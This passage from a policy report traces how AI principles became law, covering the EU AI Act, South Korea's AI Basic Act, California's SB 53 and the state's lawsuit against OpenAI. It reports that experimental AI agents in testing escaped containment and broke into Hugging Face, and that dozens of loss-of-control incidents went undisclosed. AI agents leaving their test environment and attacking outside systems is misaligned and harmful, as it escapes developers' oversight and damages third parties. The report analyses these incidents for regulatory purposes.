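The European Union chose a general AI law instead, and its ethics guidelines influenced binding rules more than any national strategy in the table did. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the guidelines, which set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and it became law in 2024. Most of the requirements reappear in the Act as duties for "high-risk" systems.

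| Requirement in 2019 | Closest duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and override it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality standards for training and test data |
| Transparency | Clear instructions for the organisation that uses the system |
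| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of the data for biases that could lead to discrimination |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Risk management, technical documentation and logs |

The Act passes the three tests of influence. It came after the guidelines, its preamble cites them and lists the seven principles, and the Commission was not preparing an AI bill when it appointed the group. The Act also drew on EU product safety law for its system of checks before a product goes on sale, much as Singapore's guidelines took their inventories from model risk management.

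The Commission had appointed the experts who wrote the guidelines. Because it alone can propose most EU laws, it could put their ideas to legislators without first persuading a ministry or regulator. Kenya's ICT ministry and India's NITI Aayog were in a much weaker position to do this.

The law did not take full effect when it passed. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027. Companies also need technical standards to show that they comply, and Chowdhury and Das report that the bodies writing those standards missed their deadline and were aiming for late 2026.

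If the new date holds, the EU will have taken eight years and eight months to move from ethics guidelines to duties that apply to a lender's credit-scoring model. Singapore will have taken almost ten years to move from its principles to the last of its guidelines, which are not binding. The EU's general law would therefore be no slower than the slowest sector route. It is also much tougher, since a breach of the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

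The Act still depends on existing regulators. When a bank uses a high-risk system, the country's financial supervisor normally checks compliance. The Act also covers fields that had no such supervisor. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to meet similar duties, whereas no employment authority in Brazil or Britain requires it to test the software.

South Korea's national AI strategy, published in December 2019, called for basic legislation on AI. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems that screen loan applicants, and requires companies to manage the risks, provide human oversight and tell people they are dealing with AI.

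The penalties are mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. After that, it can fine a lender directly for failing to tell applicants about its AI. If the lender's human oversight is poor, the ministry must first order an improvement and can fine the lender only if it ignores the order. The grace period makes sense for small companies that have never dealt with an AI regulator, but it also means the Act has been in force for almost a year without the threat of a fine.

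Most other attempts at a general AI law have failed or stalled, including those in Canada, Brazil, Kenya and China. Peru is an exception among developing countries. According to Adams and colleagues, its September 2025 decree contains binding rules in several areas, including a ban on manipulative uses of AI.

Pursuing a general AI law is risky for most countries. Such a law can protect people whom no sector regulator protects, but a government may spend years on it and get nothing. The attempt does little harm if regulators keep working in the meantime, as they did in Brazil and Canada, but it is harmful if they wait for the law before using the powers they already have.

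### Is this mainly a story about finance?

Seven of the 12 successful texts concern banks, insurers or investment firms, and so do the main texts in Canada and Indonesia. Financial firms need licences and expect inspections, and they were already used to keeping lists of their models. One could reasonably argue that these cases show how bank supervision works but reveal little about AI policy.

The critic is right about supervisory expectations. All four texts at that step are about finance, and each builds on controls that many firms already had. Canada's guideline is typical. OSFI noted that many institutions had begun the necessary work before it published the final version. A company with no supervisor can't be expected to respond the same way.

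The objection is much weaker for binding rules, because five of the eight texts at the top two steps come from outside finance: China's rules for online services, the three Brazilian texts and Nigeria's data directive. Like bank supervisors, the bodies behind these texts have authority over people or companies they can identify, and they can take something valuable away. Brazil's electoral court can take away a candidacy, and China's internet regulator can suspend a service. Most countries have no regulator with similar powers over hiring software, which explains the lack of rules there better than any difference in the technology.

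### Would the rules have come without a strategy?

In most of the cases, regulators probably would have issued their rules without the national strategy. They were mainly responding to events in their own fields or updating older texts, and they seldom cited the strategy.

Still, strategies had some effect. Singapore's probably helped MAS recruit companies for its fairness trials, China's led to ethical principles and norms, and the EU's guidelines shaped a statute. In each case, the government body behind the document could also take a practical next step itself. A strategy that ends by proposing a new council usually leaves that step to someone else.

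A larger comparison could show more clearly than these cases whether national strategies lead to binding sector rules. Adams and colleagues found that 73 of the 135 countries they studied had adopted a national AI policy or something equivalent, and 62 had not. Researchers could count the binding sector rules in both groups and compare countries with similar incomes and regulators. If the two groups had about as many rules, that would be strong evidence that strategies do little to produce them. The index's country data are public, but researchers would have to add sector regulators' rules, many of which are easy to miss in a search for national frameworks.

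### Do binding rules change what firms do?

A rule can be binding and still have little effect. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. Researchers at Cornell and their students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law did not cover their use of it. The law leaves that judgment largely to the employer, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the law.

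Some texts in the table have a similar weakness. US insurers decide for themselves which of their models are high-risk, and financial firms in Singapore and Canada rate the risk of their own. But a supervisor can ask to see a firm's full inventory of models and question a rating, whereas no New York official routinely inspects an employer's hiring software.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond to binding rules. Two Chinese technology companies withdrew customised AI companions shortly before new rules took effect, and Brazilian courts had deepfakes removed during the 2024 campaigns. These actions changed what users and voters could see. For credit and insurance, the published evidence is mostly about documents. A lender can have a complete inventory and a validation report for every model and still approve 60 percent of applicants from one group and 45 percent from another.

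Colorado extended its insurance regulation to car insurers in October 2025, while many other states have only the voluntary bulletin. If the regulation works as intended, unjustified differences in premiums between groups should shrink faster in Colorado than in those states. To test this, researchers would need prices from before and after the change, which regulators are in the best position to collect. Until someone makes that comparison, the highest level on the outcome scale means that an authority has used its powers, which is only indirect evidence that customers are better off.

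## What the cases predict for the commitments of frontier AI developers

Most of the regulators that turned principles into enforceable rules could take something valuable away from those they regulated, such as a licence, a good rating or a candidacy. No American authority has that power over the developers of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) wrote many of their safety promises themselves. Parts of these promises have since become law in three US states, the European Union and South Korea. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing, but mainly under much older laws.

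### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. These included having insiders and outsiders test models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year, the last of which was Apple.

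The G7 countries followed in October 2023 with the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for developers, such as managing risks throughout a model's life and reporting its limitations. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own descriptions of how they apply the code, but it does not check them.

The commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were the most demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which the company considered risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Sixteen companies signed at first and 20 in the end.

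All three texts are statements on the outcome scale. The Seoul text comes closest to being checkable by outsiders, because a company either has published a framework or has not. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the same action can break a company's commitment if its thresholds are strict but not if they are loose.

### How well companies kept them

The most detailed compliance study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI, with an average of a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

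Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores set only a lower limit on compliance, because they measure disclosure and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. The researchers also found the commitments so vaguely worded that it was often unclear what would satisfy them, and they criticised the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor the companies.

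A high score also did not guarantee safe conduct. Eleven months after the study, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could have scored 100 percent and still had the same accident, because none of the eight commitments specifically dealt with keeping a model contained during testing.

Signatories have a mixed record on the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a safety framework, according to a count by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its rivals had made no such promise, and it did not want to stop alone. Publishing a framework is easier than keeping to it, and a signatory cannot easily keep a demanding promise if its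 competitors are free to ignore theirs.

### From promises to statutes

| Law | Applies from | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | January 2026 | Over 10^26 computing operations in training; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
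| EU: AI Act, with a code of practice | August 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2026 | Normally over 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | January 2026 | From 10^26 operations | Identify and reduce risks; monitor and respond to safety incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000), after an ignored order |

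California was the first US state to enact a frontier AI law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

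CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. It also found that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practice became law. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a duty that none of the newer state bills contains. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the final versions. Illinois kept a form of this requirement, so it will be the first state to show whether independent auditors can do the work.

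The Seoul commitments preceded SB 53 and contain its main duty, but they were probably not its source. SB 1047 already called for a written safety protocol in February 2024, three months before the summit, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023. Legislators therefore seem to have borrowed from individual companies' practice, which the Seoul summit spread to more companies. Even so, the link between a voluntary text and a binding rule is stronger here than for most national AI strategies.

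In the EU, by contrast, legislators first agreed on binding duties for the largest models, in December 2023, and independent experts then wrote a voluntary code of practice explaining how to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes and take a model off the EU market. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

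Developers face almost no financial risk if they breach South Korea's duties for the largest models, because the AI Basic Act's small fines and grace period apply to those duties too. Developers must report to the science ministry how they carried out the duties.

### Holding a developer to its own text

SB 53 lets large developers decide what safety commitments to make, then makes those commitments binding. It does not specify how safe a model must be. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to certain subjects, such as how it tests for dangerous capabilities. If the developer departs from the framework, the attorney general can sue.

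Lawmakers chose this method because they knew less about the technology than the companies did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called the approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The Monetary Authority of Singapore took a similar approach to measuring fairness when, in its testing project, it asked lenders to choose a measure in advance and write it down.

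The first dispute under SB 53 showed how much depends on the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous wording can thus give a company a defence, although a court need not accept it.

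A developer can also change its framework under SB 53, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This discourages developers from quietly weakening their commitments, but the state has no power to reject a weaker framework. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can tell a bank to improve a risk policy that the supervisor dislikes. SB 53 may even encourage weaker frameworks, because a precise promise is now riskier to make than a vague one.

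Verification is the other weak point. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is roughly what has happened. In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Neither accusation has led to a known penalty under SB 53.

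Courts could also limit what a state can make companies publish. xAI has challenged another California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data. According to LawAI, the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also argues that the law violates free speech. A district court denied xAI's request to block the law, and the appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. A ruling for xAI would not automatically affect SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, but it would encourage a challenge to SB 53.

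### An attack below the reporting threshold

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if danger is imminent (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*). However, a loss of control counts under the statute only if it causes death or bodily injury. The drafters had prepared for a catastrophe, so the law did not cover the first serious case, a break-in in which nobody was hurt.

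The EU's rules have a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the attack may fit none of the categories in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to close the gap in its guidelines for general-purpose models by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. Those guidelines carry weight because the Commission enforces that part of the Act, but a court might still follow the Act's own wording instead.

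Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had to explain the attack anyway, so it had little to lose from a reporting duty that would also apply to its competitors.

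### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law as legal grounds, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, and judges have applied it to lead paint and blocked roads.

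The deception claim depends on OpenAI's voluntary promises to the public that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the testing environment was flawed, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If the state proves this, a voluntary promise will have become the basis for a penalty. The nuisance claim does not require a promise, because it concerns the danger of the testing itself.

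California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company the foundation controls, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. Courts can count misleading statements instead, which is how California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic implants under this and a related law.

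OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The comparison with other labs describes the industry fairly, but it is a weak defence against a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

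The investigation shows that it is harder to get information from a company that has no supervisor. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A bank examiner who asked for a list of incidents would normally get it within days, because the bank will need the supervisor's goodwill next year as well.

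Bonta had more leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed to restructure and he was responsible for protecting the charity that controlled it. He secured safety concessions after a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). During that time, OpenAI was in much the same position as a firm applying for a licence.

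Others are using the same kinds of law. In June the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law over harm to ChatGPT's users. In November four non-profit groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint quotes the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence. Private groups have a harder task than Bonta, because the Unfair Competition Law requires them to show that they themselves lost money or property.

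### Bills in Congress

No federal statute specifically governs frontier models. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release, and five developers have agreements with a federal testing centre. The same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government can therefore stop a model's distribution quickly under existing law, but only for national security reasons.

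The proposals in Congress differ widely. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw the most advanced systems and pause other work, as Reason reported. The House draft of June 2026 would instead stop states from regulating AI development through laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

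Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would still add a domestic power to block a model, which SB 53 lacks, but the government would seldom be able to meet the standard for using it.

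All bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

### Which conditions the developers meet

In the national cases, enforceable texts nearly always came from a body that could enforce them. The White House could not penalise a company for breaking the 2023 commitments, and they remained non-binding, as the cases would predict for a central strategy without an enforcer. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act each name an enforcer. In a little over a year, developers have gone from having no such enforcer to having several.

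Governments can also use existing powers, as the California suit and the export controls show. But attorneys general mostly act after the harm has occurred, and each case takes years. Britain's financial regulator has the same difficulty with its older duties, although it has a continuing relationship with the firms.

A licence, or a substitute for one, is the condition developers mostly fail to meet. California can fine a developer $1 million for violating SB 53, a small sum for a company that earns billions, but the law does not let the state suspend a model. The EU can remove a model from its market. China's internet regulator has a similar power, and large companies there often change a product before the regulator acts. The AI Act is therefore more likely than any of the state laws to change developers' conduct without a penalty, provided they believe the Commission would use its power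 against an American company during a trade dispute.

Someone also has to check that developers keep their commitments. New York placed its new oversight office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess developers and report every year. It is the closest thing the United States has to a supervisor for this industry, and its staff will have colleagues who know how to read a risk policy and ask for the evidence behind it.

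Money will matter for applying these rules, because an office that wants to check a frontier developer's tests has to compete with the developer for staff, whereas a supervisor of lenders can hire statisticians at ordinary salaries.

Frontier AI developers are easier to regulate than banks in two respects. There are only a handful of them, and they already have written frameworks, testing teams and records. Bank supervisors made quick progress where firms already kept inventories of their models, and a regulator could build on the developers' records in the same way.

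Narrow rules that followed a specific event came fastest in every country. Brazil's electoral court banned cloned voices within months of a faked recording. The Hugging Face attack is such an event, and the matching rule would only need to require developers to report every incident in which an agent leaves its test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Rules are harder to enforce on AI developers that operate across borders. A Singaporean bank cannot leave Singapore and keep its customers there, but a developer can train a model in one country and serve it from another. South Korea requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, which gives the ministry a contact in the country. The EU relies on the size of its market to get foreign developers to comply. Smaller countries lack a large market, and most have no developer within their jurisdiction.

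### Pressure through the banks

Developers could also face demands from their customers. Financial regulators in Singapore, India and Britain hold firms responsible for the AI they buy, so banks will want their suppliers to be accountable to them for the models they provide.

Suppose a bank in Singapore uses a general-purpose model to draft replies to complaints. In late 2028 an examiner asks what the bank knows about the model's errors and what happens when the developer updates it. The bank needs test results, advance notice of changes and prompt warning of security incidents, so it asks the developer to put these in the contract. The developer may refuse a single bank. But if 200 banks send similar questionnaires, answering each separately becomes expensive, and the developer will prefer to write one set of documents and standard terms for all. Each customer can then hold the developer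 to its promises by claiming damages or leaving, without any AI regulator.

Cloud computing has already gone through this process. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms' contracts for critical technology services to give the firm and its supervisor rights of access and audit. The large cloud companies offer standard terms that include these rights. Many banks use AI models through those same companies, which have far more bargaining power than a bank and can pass the requirements on to the developer.

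This route has serious limits. Banks care whether a model is accurate, available and protects their data. They have no reason to ask whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and no right to ask about models they do not buy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not sold to anyone, so contracts with banks would not have covered them. Banks' bargaining power also depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from the financial sector. If financial firms together paid $200 million a year to a developer that earns $20 billion, they would account for 1 percent of its sales.

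Investors may have more influence than banks. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and the non-profits' complaint cites the company's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Once a company is listed, misleading investors about safety can break securities law, which an experienced regulator and many private lawyers enforce. This would make some safety claims enforceable without new law. But securities law protects shareholders, and a company can reduce its liability by warning of every risk and promising very little.

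### Is finance the wrong comparison?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating frontier developers as companies, as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of regulating each model. It reasoned that products in these industries change too quickly for product-specific rules to keep up.

Three differences between banks and AI developers give good reason to doubt the comparison. Bank supervisors can check a credit model's predicted defaults against actual ones, but nobody can check a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe that way, and a developer could follow a flawless process and still be badly mistaken about the risk. Banks also accept supervision in return for benefits such as deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank, and developers receive no such benefits. Finally, a bad loan harms the bank first, while much of the harm from an AI accident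 falls on people outside the company.

The slow pace of this process is a further problem because frontier models change substantially within months. Singapore took eight years to go from principles to guidelines. In international bank supervision, the Basel Committee took 14 years, from starting work in 1974 to agreeing on its first capital standard in 1988.

These objections are strong reasons not to copy the content of bank supervision, but weaker reasons not to copy its method, in which a supervisor has a continuing relationship with a firm and can ask for records before anything goes wrong. Although catastrophes are too rare to count, near misses happen often enough to be counted. A supervisor entitled to the list of OpenAI's 80 incidents could have learned a great deal from it by July 2026. Aviation authorities learn from close calls in this way without waiting for crashes.

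The lack of a bargain is a harder problem. Developers may eventually want something from the state, such as protection from liability or a single federal law in place of many state ones, and Anthropic's draft suggests that some would accept supervision in exchange. Until then, a state has to impose supervision by statute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, argues that California should strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Both steps would move the state towards supervision without requiring a licence.

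### Predictions

The probabilities in the table are judgements based on the conditions above, not calculations. Each prediction has a date, so readers can check whether it was right.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California amends SB 53 so that developers must report loss of control even when nobody is injured | End of 2027 | 70 percent | No such amendment becomes law |
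| At least two of the five developers named above weaken or qualify a promise to pause or withhold a model | End of 2027 | 75 percent | Published frameworks show fewer than two such changes after today |
| The European Commission fines no developer under the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | End of 2027 | 85 percent | One fine, of any size |
| No US federal law in force requires government approval before a developer releases a model | End of 2027 | 90 percent | Such a requirement takes effect |
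| The first payment by one of the five to a US state over the safety of its testing, or its claims about it, comes under an older general law | End of 2028 | 65 percent | A payment under SB 53 or a similar statute comes first, or there is none |
| New York's office publishes expectations for safety frameworks that are more detailed than the statute | End of 2028 | 60 percent | The office publishes only its annual reports, or nothing |
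| At least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish terms that give financial customers' supervisors access to evidence from model tests | End of 2028 | 55 percent | Fewer than two do |

The amendment to SB 53 is likely because it is narrow, follows a specific event and has the support of the company that caused the event. The main threat is a federal law that stops states from regulating AI development, which would also undermine the prediction about New York.

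Commission officials will probably begin by requesting information and corrections, as new regulators usually do. A fine before the end of 2027 would show that a general AI law can reach the top of the outcome scale faster than one would expect from its slow start.

The prediction about older laws is the best test of the argument about existing powers. Bonta already has a case under two of those laws, and it will most likely end in a settlement. But he could include SB 53 in a settlement, or bring a separate case over a missing risk assessment, which is much easier to prove than a public nuisance.

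Large banks have the strongest reasons to demand access to test evidence, and cloud companies have shown that suppliers can provide it. But a developer may decide that its test results are too sensitive to share, or offer banks a summary that supervisors accept. Even if banks do get access, the contract terms will very probably leave out experimental models. A published contract that covered them would show that customers can influence more of a developer's work than any of the finance cases suggest.

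A fatal accident could overturn the prediction about federal approval within months. Drug bills had been stuck in Congress for years when a poisonous medicine killed about 100 Americans in 1937. Congress created a federal drug approval system the next year.
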